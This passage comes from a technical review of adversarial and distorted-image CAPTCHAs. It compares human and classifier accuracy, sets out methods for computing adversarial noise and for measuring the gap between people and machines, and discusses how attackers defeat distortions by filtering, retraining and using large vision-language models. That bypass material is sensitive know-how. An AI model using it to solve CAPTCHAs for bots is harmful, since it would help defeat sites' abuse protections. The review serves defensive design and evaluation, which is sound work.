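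Litman and Hajaj tested two ways of finding such labels. The first uses a fixed list of the labels that most often appear alongside each true label in a classifier's top five, based on 50,000 photographs. The second ranks the labels by their scores for each picture. With both methods, they usually skip the closest labels and take one around tenth place, because they expect the closest ones to produce trivial or confusing changes.

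Their other improvement is to keep the size of each gradient. The sign method changes a pixel that barely affects the answer as much as one that affects it strongly. Litman and Hajaj first divide all the gradients by the largest, which gives numbers $N$ between −1 and 1, and then change the picture as follows:

$$x' = x - \big[\epsilon N + \epsilon_s\,(\operatorname{sign}(N) - N)\big]$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and a pixel's gradient is a tenth of the largest, the sign method changes that pixel by 0.02 and the first term changes it by only 0.002. The smaller changes give a cleaner picture, but a median filter can undo them more easily. The filter's success rate, presumably a percentage, was 14.07 with the first term alone and 3.97 with the sign method.

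The second term adds back some noise where the gradient is weak. With $\epsilon_s$ at 0.005, the same pixel changes by 0.0065. With $\epsilon_s$ equal to $\epsilon$, the formula becomes the sign method. Adding the second term reduced the filter's success rate to 3.07, slightly lower than with the sign method.

The two improvements together cut the noise roughly in half. On EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, the average noise was 67.7 with the sign method and a random wrong label. Keeping the gradient sizes reduced it to 47.2, and also choosing the label from the fixed list reduced it to 35.4. The average picture needed fewer than seven steps on every network, so the sheepdog was an unusually difficult case.

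Litman and Hajaj then retrained a small network, MobileNetV2, in five rounds, adding 10,000 newly altered pictures each time. With random wrong labels, the number of steps needed to fool the network rose from 43 after the first round to 62 after the fifth. When they chose wrong labels by each label's score for the picture, the number rose only from 21 to 24.

These results show that a site can easily keep making new pictures if it has a copy of the attacker's retrained network. They don't show how many of the older pictures the retrained network could recognise, which matters more to an attacker who has collected them. Litman and Hajaj also didn't test the pictures on people. They assume that a picture with less noise is easier for visitors, which is plausible, but we don't know how much easier.

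### Random and computed noise on characters

*A blessing in disguise* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2019) reports the test mentioned earlier, in which computed noise reduced software's accuracy at reading characters far more than people's. Random noise reduced people's accuracy but hardly affected the software.

The software regained accuracy on images with computed noise when a program first turned every pixel black or white, as had happened with the handwritten digits. Zhang, Sang and colleagues therefore included this step in their calculation of the noise. A sharp black-and-white threshold has no useful gradient, because a slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the output. They replaced it in the calculation with a smooth S-shaped curve that rises steeply near the threshold, so they could find noise that would survive the real threshold.

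They then tested four-character puzzles on a solver and on 164 people. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the solver and the people read correctly. The harder puzzles had more complicated content even before any noise was added.

| Puzzle | Solver, no noise | People, no noise | Solver, computed noise | People, computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 99 | 0 | 94 |
| Medium | 91 | 73 | 0 | 65 |
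| Hard | 81 | 56 | 4 | 49 |

Making the puzzles more complicated lowered people's success rate more than the solver's. Without noise, people's success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones, and the solver's was 19 points lower. Adding computed noise lowered people's success rate by only 5 to 8 points and the solver's by at least 77. On the easy puzzles with this noise, people's success rate was 94 points higher than the solver's.

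That gap is a best case, because the solver used exactly the filters the designers had planned for. When the designers left the filters out of the noise calculation, the solver still read 68.4% of the noisy easy puzzles.

### When the solver uses a different model

A designer computes the noise from one model, or a few, but doesn't know which model a solver will use. The method therefore depends on transfer, the degree to which a distortion made to fool one model also fools others. *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019) notes that researchers have no generally accepted explanation for transfer. In their 2019 paper on non-robust features, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that transfer may occur because separately trained networks learn many of the same fragile patterns, so reversing those patterns misleads all of them.

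Noise computed from one model can work less well on another, even a similar one. Zhang, Sang and colleagues built four solvers that differed mainly in their convolutional networks. Puzzles made to fool the DenseNet solver reduced its accuracy to 3%, but the GoogLeNet solver still solved 23% of them. Noise computed from the other three solvers at once reduced the accuracy of all four to 3% or less.

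That is encouraging, but all four were small convolutional networks built for the same task. The three networks that DeepCAPTCHA fooled were also similar to the one that produced its noise. Neither result is much evidence of how such noise would affect a large vision-language model trained on different pictures.

For this reason, Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues (2020) considered ordinary adversarial noise too inconsistent, and used adversarial patches instead in *Capture the Bot*. A patch is a small, visible picture that makes a classifier more likely to give a chosen label. A program adjusts the patch over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations until it works almost anywhere. Hitaj and colleagues computed their patches from six networks together.

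One of their puzzles asks the visitor to select the flagpoles among nine pictures. The flagpoles carry patches that a classifier recognises as a camera or a hammer, and the other pictures carry patches that it recognises as a flagpole. A solver that relies on its classifier would choose the other pictures instead of the flagpoles. People can see the patches, but they can also see the flagpoles beside them. Like the geometric masks of Jabary and colleagues, the patches give up the invisibility of adversarial noise.

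Hitaj and colleagues also computed noise-like pictures that networks labelled as real objects with over 99% confidence, but enlarging these from 224 to 299 pixels across destroyed the effect. Websites show the same CAPTCHA at different sizes on phones and computers, so a designer has to check that the effect survives resizing.

Noisy pictures have also appeared in reCAPTCHA. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) suggests that the noise was adversarial, although that is a guess about Google's method. An object detector found 114 of the 203 objects in these pictures. It found 149 after training on ordinary variations of its training pictures, and 167 after further training on perturbed pictures.

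The detector's success rate rose from 56% to 82% overall, and about two-thirds of the improvement came from the ordinary variations. There is no score for the same pictures without noise, so the remaining 18% may include objects that were hard to detect even without it. The extra training also raised the number of wrongly labelled objects from 1 to 13. Still, retraining removed much of the difficulty without requiring the attacker to know how Google had made the noise.

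### Use on a live website

A site can adapt its noise too if it can learn something about the solver. In *Text Captcha Is Dead?*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2020) criticised earlier designs for requiring prior knowledge of the attacker's model. They deployed their own adversarial text CAPTCHA on a large online platform, which showed it to visitors already flagged by its existing checks as likely attackers. The system used the attackers' answers to identify which pictures had fooled their models and adjusted later puzzles accordingly. Shi and colleagues reported that attackers' success rate fell significantly.

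This reduces the disadvantage of moving first, since the site also gains information from every attempt by a bot. It works best against a solver that stays the same for a while. An attacker could respond by switching models often or deliberately giving some wrong answers.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 adversarial CAPTCHA designs and found no evidence of sustained use for any of them. Their list omits Shi and colleagues' deployment, so it somewhat understates what people have tried in practice. Testing has also been narrow. Twelve of the designs use characters or ordinary pictures, and researchers tested these against convolutional networks, adding text-recognition software in one case. None of the 12 was tested against a vision-language model, and only four were tested against a solver that had adapted to the protection.

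Zhang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless expect the approach to keep working, because neither larger models nor new architectures have eliminated adversarial examples. That is a good reason to think a designer can still fool a model whose weights are available. But a CAPTCHA has to fool models whose weights the designer may never see, including commercial ones that an attacker can rent. Noise computed from one model therefore has to fool others, and the published CAPTCHA studies offer little evidence that it does.

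### Effects on people

Computed noise can also influence people, although much less than it influences classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed noise from several models whose first stage they had adapted to resemble early human vision. Noise that transferred strongly between models swayed people's answers when they saw the pictures only briefly.

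In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when they could look for as long as they wanted. They could still clearly see what the pictures showed, so an effect of this size should rarely make a visitor fail a CAPTCHA.

The noise's effect on people could matter more when two answers are hard to tell apart. If a designer uses noise to push a photograph of one dog breed towards a similar breed and offers both as answers, the noise would nudge the visitor towards the wrong one. DeepCAPTCHA avoids this by leaving the wrong label that the noise targets out of the answers. Designers who use Litman and Hajaj's nearby labels have more reason to do the same, and to leave out close lookalikes too.

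## Measuring people and classifiers on the same images

Many of the results so far leave the gap between people and machines uncertain because people and programs took different tests, as in the MI-CAPTCHA study, or because nobody tested people, as with Jabary and colleagues' masks. A fairly simple experiment avoids both problems, but its details can change the result a great deal.

### Setting up the comparison

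The designer should give people and classifiers the same distorted pictures and the same answers to choose from. The test should include several strengths of each distortion, with the undistorted photographs as a baseline.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) applied six artificial distortions at five strengths to photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as birds, boats and chairs. One distortion covers the picture with geometric shapes, much like hCaptcha's overlays. The researchers adjusted the strengths so that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, and removed photographs that showed objects from more than one category. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers, viewing each picture for 2.5 seconds.

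The best models matched or beat the best people. They did far better than people when geometric shapes, pasted stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares covered the picture, and about as well on the other distortions. But people still beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines.

This comparison favors people, because Li and colleagues used the best person's score for each distortion and strength. If the answers were evenly spread, each person saw only about 20 pictures at each combination, so the best of the 19 scores partly reflects luck. A CAPTCHA has to suit ordinary visitors, so a designer should compare the average person with the best available solver.

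Giving people and classifiers the same answer choices takes some work, since an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels and few people know them all. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) let people choose among 16 categories and scored each category for the classifier by averaging its confidence over the matching labels. Suppose a classifier gives 0.30 each to "minibus", "school bus" and "trolleybus". No single label has a high share, but together the three bus labels have 0.90 of the total. Averaging instead of adding prevents a category such as dogs, which has over a hundred labels, from scoring highest just because it has so many.

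The choice of images can also create a gap between people and classifiers. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used one network, EfficientNet, to pick images of rotated objects, about half of which it had labelled correctly. Five other networks averaged 80% on the images that EfficientNet got right and 54% on those it got wrong, while people did about equally well on both. A CAPTCHA designer who uses only images that fool one classifier should measure the gap with other classifiers.

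Each person should see a given photograph at only one distortion strength, because anyone who has recognised a mild version will also recognise a stronger one. The order of the photographs should differ from person to person, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

Results on undistorted images show how many mistakes are unrelated to the distortion. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, people with unlimited time correctly identified 98% of upright objects, and most of their errors were probably wrong key presses or misunderstood labels.

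More answers give a more precise result. If people get 90% of about 140 answers right, the 95% confidence interval, a range that would include the true rate in about 95% of such experiments, is roughly 85% to 95%. With about 385 answers, it narrows to 87–93%. These figures assume independent answers, so 385 answers from four people are much weaker evidence about visitors in general than one answer each from 385 people. The viewers should also resemble the site's visitors. Li and colleagues tested students with normal or corrected vision and no colour blindness, which suits a vision experiment but leaves out many of the people a CAPTCHA might exclude.

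### How long people can look

Vision scientists often show a picture for about 200 milliseconds, then immediately replace it with a masking pattern such as coloured noise. People have no time to look around the picture, and the pattern probably interrupts the brain's further processing of it. The experiment therefore measures roughly what people recognise at first glance, which is more comparable to the output of a network that processes each picture in a single pass.

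People recognize a clearly visible object almost as well after a glance as after a longer look. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) describes an experiment in which people who saw pictures for 100 milliseconds reached about 92% of the accuracy they had with two seconds. People need longer to recognize objects in harder pictures. Ollikka and colleagues asked people and models to choose between two labels for each object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

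| Viewer | Upright objects | Objects in unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds and a masking pattern | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| People, 150 milliseconds and a masking pattern | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

On unusual poses, people beat the five networks by under 3 points when they saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and by almost 32 points when they had unlimited time, although they took only about two seconds on average. An experiment with the same pictures and networks could therefore find almost no gap or a very large one, depending on the viewing time. One vision-language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, had already closed the large gap.

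Viewing time matters even more when much of the object is missing. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, tested people on ten of the minimal recognizable images described earlier, patches that people can only just name. People named 18% of them at 200 milliseconds with a masking pattern, 45% at 200 milliseconds without one, and 69% with unlimited time. From 200 milliseconds with a masking pattern to unlimited time, the figure rose from 34% to 93% for slightly larger patches, but only from 99% to 100% for whole objects.

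A 200-millisecond test can thus badly underestimate how well people recognise images with missing features, the kind a CAPTCHA designer may want to use. Burgert and colleagues also used 200 milliseconds, so website visitors would probably keep more than 76% of their accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle.

A visitor with ten seconds can look over the parts of a picture, try an interpretation and compare it with the answers on offer. A test of a CAPTCHA should therefore leave the picture on the screen until the person answers or the site's time limit runs out, and record how long the answer took. It should also use ordinary phones and computers. The students in Li and colleagues' experiment sat in a dark room and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they were probably more careful than someone trying to buy a concert ticket.

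### Why lower confidence is not failure

A distortion can sharply reduce a classifier's confidence without stopping a solver. Suppose a puzzle shows four tiles and asks for the two that contain a bus. The table gives invented figures for a classifier's confidence that each tile contains a bus, without distortion and with each of two distortion patterns.

| Pattern | First bus | Second bus | Lorry | Garden | Two highest tiles |
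|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Both buses |
| Dots | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Both buses |
| Stripes | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.02 | First bus and lorry |

The dots reduce the average confidence for the two buses from 0.94 to 0.25, but the solver still passes because the buses have the highest scores. The stripes leave the average at about 0.49, but the solver fails because the lorry now ranks above the second bus. A designer who looked only at confidence would therefore choose the dots, which don't stop the solver.

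If the puzzle doesn't say how many tiles contain a bus, the solver needs a cutoff score. Under the dots, a cutoff of 0.5 would miss both buses, but any cutoff between 0.06 and 0.19 would select exactly the right tiles. An attacker could find such a cutoff from a few solved puzzles. No cutoff works for the stripes. The useful measure is therefore how often a solver passes under the puzzle's own rules, with a cutoff chosen using other distorted pictures.

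Confidence also depends on how the classifier's developers scale its raw scores. In the earlier example with a cat, a chicken and a dog, the confidence in "chicken" was 0.69. If the developers divide every score by 2 before applying softmax, the confidence falls to 0.52, but the three labels stay in the same order.

Developers do this to improve calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

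$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers. In one group of 60, its average confidence is 0.9 and it gets 75% right. In the other group of 40, its average confidence is 0.6 and it gets 55% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Calibration on clean photographs may not carry over to distorted ones, so a designer has to measure it again at each distortion strength.

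A solver that skips puzzles when its confidence is low needs a classifier whose confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A classifier that gave every answer a confidence of 0.3 and was right 30% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but the solver couldn't use those scores to choose which pictures to skip. A designer should therefore also report accuracy on the pictures where the classifier is most confident, such as the top tenth.

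People's confidence is also an imperfect guide to their accuracy. Benoni and colleagues found similar accuracy for whole objects shown for 50 milliseconds (73%) and minimal images shown without a time limit (69%). But people's average confidence in their correct answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.7 for the whole objects and 4.9 for the minimal images. Asking visitors how sure they feel can help find unpleasant puzzles, but it doesn't replace checking their answers.

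### Why similarity scores cannot replace viewers

Human tests cost money, so researchers sometimes rely on computed similarity scores instead, as Jabary and colleagues did. One common measure, SSIM (structural similarity), compares small windows of the two pictures. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a window is:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

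Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightness of the window in each picture, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ measure its contrast, and $\sigma_{xy}$ measures whether the two pictures get brighter and darker in the same places within the window. The score is 1 when the two windows are identical.

Suppose a program turns a black letter on white into a white letter on black. In a window that is half black and half white, the average brightness and the contrast stay the same, but the bright and dark areas swap. The score is therefore close to −1, the lowest possible, although people can read the letter as easily as before. Datta's cropping and stretching would also lower the score without making a picture much harder for people to recognize.

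Ullman and colleagues' minimal images suggest that scores can also be too high, because a barely noticeable reduction in one of these images can stop most people from recognising it.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Its developers adjusted it to match people's judgements of which of two altered patches looks closer to an original, which is a different task from naming an object. The test is also partly circular because it relies on a network, so noise designed to disturb networks can change the LPIPS score a lot while people barely notice it.

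Similarity scores can still help find pictures that a program has damaged far more than intended. They can also help compare settings of a single distortion, but only after human answers have shown how the score relates to accuracy.

### Whether people and classifiers make the same mistakes

Two observers with equal accuracy can fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. Which pictures they fail on matters because a CAPTCHA designer can discard the ones that people fail on. If classifiers fail on the same pictures, discarding them raises both scores and may not widen the gap between people's accuracy and classifiers'.

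Error consistency measures how far two observers' failures coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues first calculate how often the observers would agree by chance, counting it as agreement when both are right or both are wrong:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two observers' accuracies, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. Error consistency, $\kappa$, is 1 when the observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 when their failures coincide only as often as expected by chance.

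If both observers are 95% accurate, they agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of pictures. If they actually agree on 95%, then $\kappa$ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. At this level of agreement on 1,000 pictures, each observer makes 50 mistakes, but only 25 of these are on the same pictures. Chance would produce two or three shared mistakes.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret $\kappa$ as a rate of copying. For two equally accurate observers, a $\kappa$ of 0.47 is what would result if one copied the other on 47% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

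Error consistency is unreliable when mistakes are rare. Suppose the two observers with 95% accuracy see only 100 pictures and make five mistakes each. If they share two mistakes, $\kappa$ is 0.37, and one more shared mistake raises it to 0.58. Klein and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 answers per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. A designer might therefore have to measure error consistency on pictures that are too hard for a CAPTCHA.

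A large difference in accuracy also limits $\kappa$. If people are right 95% of the time and a classifier 60%, $\kappa$ can't exceed about 0.15, even if the classifier fails on every picture that people fail on. A good CAPTCHA makes the two accuracies very different, so a low $\kappa$ between people and solvers is weak evidence that they recognise objects differently. $\kappa$ is more useful for comparing solvers, because it can show whether pictures that stop one are likely to stop another.

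Geirhos and colleagues found that 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet made errors on the same images as one another even more consistently than people did. The networks' error consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on images with conflicting shape and texture. This difference would help a CAPTCHA designer who faced only such networks. In Li and colleagues' newer experiment, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, and several of the models with less human-like errors were at least as accurate as people, so a solver doesn't need to make human-like mistakes to pass.

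### A difficulty scale based on people

Strength settings can't be compared across distortions, since a blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 measure different things. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, instead place each distortion on a common scale according to how much it lowers people's accuracy. They first convert each viewer's accuracy $a$ into a logit, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out scores near 100%. The difficulty score is then:

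$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the average logits for distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted pictures. More negative scores mean harder pictures. If the average logit for undistorted pictures is 2.2 (90% accuracy) and the standard deviation is 0.3, a distortion that lowers the average to 1.1 (75% accuracy) scores about −3.7, and one that lowers it to 0 (50% accuracy) scores about −7.3.

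Xu and colleagues applied the scale to 14 kinds of distortion, reusing human answers that researchers in Tübingen had published in 2021, and compared people with 31 models. A statistical procedure that looks for clusters sorted the scores into four regimes:

- **Reference:** undistorted pictures and some that are only lightly distorted.
- **Near:** people's accuracy falls moderately.
- **Far:** people do much worse, and different distortions affect them in different ways.
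- **Extreme:** people do no better than guessing.

In the near regime, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label. A designer could therefore improve human accuracy by discarding those pictures or leaving that label out of the answer choices. In the far regime, mistakes varied more from person to person, so discarding pictures would help less.

To compare models with people, Xu and colleagues averaged error consistency with a measure of how often two observers choose the same wrong label, then divided the result by the corresponding score between people. Under mild distortion, the near regime, convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, except on blurred images. In the far regime, transformers were more human-like. Vision-language models scored well in both regimes, but no model matched the agreement between people. The paper's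 introduction contradicts its abstract and results about which models made the most human-like mistakes.

These rankings deserve some caution. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the same Tübingen data and still found a difference between people and models, but many differences between individual models were too small to be reliable. Xu and colleagues compare whole families of models, which is safer than comparing individual models, but most combinations of distortion and strength had only four human viewers.

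The regimes also depend on viewing time. The Tübingen viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then a masking pattern, so some pictures in the far or even the extreme regime might be recognisable to a website visitor who has ten seconds to look. A CAPTCHA designer can use the formula, but should calculate the scores from people who had a realistic amount of time.

### Checking a published comparison

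Uppur, Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *Improving CAPTCHA Robustness via Controlled Image Corruptions*, compared people with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on distorted text CAPTCHAs. They applied seven corruptions at five strengths to 120 images. The 23 people, aged 20 to 25, read 20 images each. Without corruption, the models read 90% of the images correctly and people read 100%. Each table cell gives the models' combined accuracy followed by people's, in per cent.

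| Corruption | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 100 / 100 | 75.0 / 100 | 62.5 / 90.9 | 25.0 / 91.7 | 25.0 / 87.0 |
| Elastic warping | 62.5 / 100 | 62.5 / 100 | 37.5 / 91.7 | 62.5 / 72.7 | 50.0 / 91.3 |
| Zoom blur | 87.5 / 100 | 62.5 / 100 | 25.0 / 81.8 | 25.0 / 65.2 | 25.0 / 65.2 |
| Impulse noise | 67.5 / 100 | 75.0 / 100 | 67.5 / 100 | 67.5 / 100 | 25.0 / 66.7 |
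| Shot noise | 87.5 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 75.0 / 100 | 37.5 / 100 | 37.5 / 58.3 |
| Snow | 87.5 / 91.7 | 67.5 / 100 | 75.0 / 100 | 50.0 / 100 | 37.5 / 100 |
| Speckle noise | 100 / 100 | 87.5 / 100 | 50.0 / 100 | 37.5 / 100 | 37.5 / 100 |

The design has several strengths. People and models read the same images, and the study includes a clean baseline and five levels of each corruption. The models' prompt was to identify the text and did not mention a CAPTCHA, which reduced the risk of counting a refusal as a reading error.

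Averaged over the seven corruptions, the models' accuracy falls from 85% at the lowest strength to 34% at the highest, while people's falls from 99% to 81%. Motion blur at strength 4 produces the largest gap in the table, 67 points. Speckle noise looks even more attractive to a designer, because people read every image at every strength.

But each cell contains very little data. Nearly all the model percentages are multiples of 12.5, which suggests about eight answers per cell, perhaps four images read by each of the two models. The only exception, 67.5, appears four times and isn't possible with eight answers, so it may be a misprint for 62.5. With eight answers, a score of 25% means two correct, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 59%. A single answer would change the score by 12.5 points, which could explain why the models seem to do better on elastic warping at strength 4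 than at strength 3.

The human percentages are consistent with 11, 12 or 23 answers per cell. People's 58.3% on the strongest shot noise would then mean seven correct answers out of 12, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 81%. The table therefore can't show which corruption works best, or at what strength people begin to struggle.

Combining cells gives more reliable results. At strength 5, the seven model scores correspond to about 19 correct answers out of 56, with an interval of roughly 23% to 47%, still well below people's average of 81%. The true uncertainty is larger, because two models' answers on the same image aren't independent tests of the corruption.

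Uppur and colleagues also combined the two models' answers into one score. A score of 50% could mean that each model read half the images, or that one read all of them and the other none. An attacker would use the better model, so a designer needs a separate score for each.

The participants were all young adults and the study reports no solving times, so it doesn't show whether older visitors could read the images or how long they would need. Uppur and colleagues suggest that similar corruptions might strengthen image CAPTCHAs, but say they didn't test this. A blur that stops a model from reading text could still let it pick the right picture, because the model has to get every character right to read a string of letters but only has to rank "bus" above the other answers to name a bus.

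## Testing the distortion against filtering, retraining and larger models

A classifier that wasn't trained on a distortion can fail on it because the distortion removed information the classifier needs, or because the distorted pictures look unlike its training photographs. An attacker can't recover the lost information, but can fix the second problem by training the classifier on distorted pictures. A gap between human and machine accuracy measured only on a classifier without this training is therefore weak evidence that a CAPTCHA will last.

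Such a comparison also favours people, who are used to looking through fog, dirty windows and bad photocopies. A fairer test uses what an attacker would use: filters that undo some of the distortion, training on distorted examples, and a much larger model. The designer should try these separately and together, on photographs that the solver hasn't trained on, and compare people with the best solver.

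### Undoing the distortion

How much a filter can recover depends on how the distortion changed the picture. Lowering the contrast, for example, moves every brightness towards mid-grey. At 30% contrast, a wall's brightness falls from 200 to about 150 and a door's rises from 100 to about 120. A filter can stretch the brightness range back out and recover almost the original picture.

At 1% contrast, the wall and door round to 129 and 128, because brightness values are whole numbers. Stretching the contrast still separates the wall from the door. But a patch of paint that was 10 levels darker than the wall now has the same value as the wall, so no filter can recover it.

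Filtering can also make a picture unlike those a classifier was trained on. Removing noise, for instance, usually softens the picture, and a network trained on sharp photographs may do badly on soft ones. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) describes earlier work that fine-tuned a network together with a module that processes each picture first. It also describes a gating network, which identifies the type and strength of a distortion and passes the picture to a network trained for it. An attacker can use this method against a site that mixes several distortions, with a separate network trained for each.

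General-purpose models are not especially good at the gating step. *DistortBench* (2026) tested 18 vision-language models on identifying the distortion in an image, with 25% expected from guessing. The best model scored 61.9%, the average person 60.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 51.6%. This probably wouldn't hinder an attacker much, since a small network could be trained on just the few distortions a site uses, which is an easier task than identifying any distortion.

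### Training on a little noise and blur

Dodge and Karam compared people with networks that had trained on the distortions in the test. They used photographs of ten dog breeds and recruited 15 people online, one of whom they excluded for getting almost everything wrong. The participants studied 25 example photographs of each breed, could look at them again during the test, and had no time limit. Three convolutional networks, already trained on ImageNet, learned the breeds from the same 250 photographs. Dodge and Karam then fine-tuned copies of the networks on noisy or blurred versions of the photographs.

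Each test picture first appeared at its strongest distortion. If the person or network got it wrong, a milder version appeared later. Without fine-tuning, the networks gave nearly all the strongly distorted pictures the same one or two labels. Fine-tuning made the networks more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than people on both noise and blur.

The scoring may have helped people slightly at the milder strengths, because a correct answer at one strength counted as correct at every milder one. Someone who made a new random guess at each of five strengths would be right at least once for 41% of the pictures, while a network that always gave the same breed would be right for only 10%. The scoring can't explain a gap at the greatest strength, where everyone had a single try.

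In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam tested eight people in a laboratory, showed each picture for only 100 milliseconds, and used eight easy categories, such as elephants and butterflies, instead of the dog breeds. The fine-tuned networks came close to people at most distortion strengths and clearly trailed them only at the highest. Dodge and Karam warn that colour alone may be enough to tell such simple categories apart, so harder pictures might have produced a larger gap.

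In both experiments, the networks learned from at most 250 photographs. An attacker can easily get more, so these results are better evidence of what a little training achieves than of how much more training could achieve.

### Beating people on one distortion and failing on the next

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on roughly a thousand times as many photographs. They first tested three ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 kinds of distortion and collected 82,880 answers from people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation.

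They then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, using about 250,000 photographs. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. The difference from Dodge and Karam's results probably comes mostly from the amount of training, although the categories and viewing times also differed.

The specialist networks did very badly on distortions they hadn't trained on, even ones that people find similar to the training distortion. For example, a network trained on noise that turns scattered pixels black or white did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel. Training on uniform noise didn't help with black and white noise either. A plausible reason is that black and white noise leaves the other pixels unchanged, so a network can learn to ignore the extreme values and rely on the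 rest, but uniform noise changes almost every pixel.

Training on many distortions didn't solve this problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on everything except uniform noise and another on everything except black and white noise. Both networks became accurate on the eight types of picture they were trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained only on that noise scored over 70%.

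### What this means for a site that rotates its distortions

A site would gain little by rotating among a fixed set of distortions, since a single network learned eight types of picture at once. Changing only the strength wouldn't help much either, because Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks on a range of strengths and an attacker can do the same.

A new kind of distortion would have stopped the 2018 networks, but only until somebody trained a network on it. The attacker wouldn't need to label any of the site's puzzles, because the method behind a CAPTCHA is supposed to be public and the attacker could apply the same distortion to photographs that already have labels. The designer would have to invent each new distortion and check that people can still recognise the objects, which over time is likely to be more work than retraining.

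Training on one distortion can also prepare a network for another. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on photographs with blur, noise or artificial snow, fog and rain. They measured how much distortion people could tolerate by gradually making an unrecognisable picture clearer until the person named the right category. They calculated a similar limit for each network.

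Training on blur made the networks more tolerant of both blur and noise. Training on noise helped a lot with noise and a little with blur. Training on bad weather helped less. The strength of the training distortion seems to matter, because networks trained on mild noise improved about as little as those trained on weather.

This appears to conflict with the 2018 experiment, in which even the network trained on blurred pictures was close to guessing on noise. Both results could be right, because Geirhos and colleagues measured accuracy at one intermediate strength of noise. A network could have become somewhat more tolerant of noise and still have failed at that strength. AlexNet and VGG-19 are also over a decade old, so the benefit for a current solver could be quite different. Still, a designer can't assume that training on old distortions won't help a solver with a new one.

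### Nineteen known distortions and three new ones

A larger test comes from content moderation, where the roles are reversed. People who want to post forbidden pictures distort them to get past a platform's classifier, while making sure that other people can still see what they show. In 2023 Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, applied 22 such distortions to ImageNet photographs. Researchers may train on 19 of them, and the other three are only for testing:

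- a coloured pattern laid over a greyscale version of the photograph
- triangular areas with different amounts of contrast
- the photograph placed at an angle inside another picture, for example on a phone screen.

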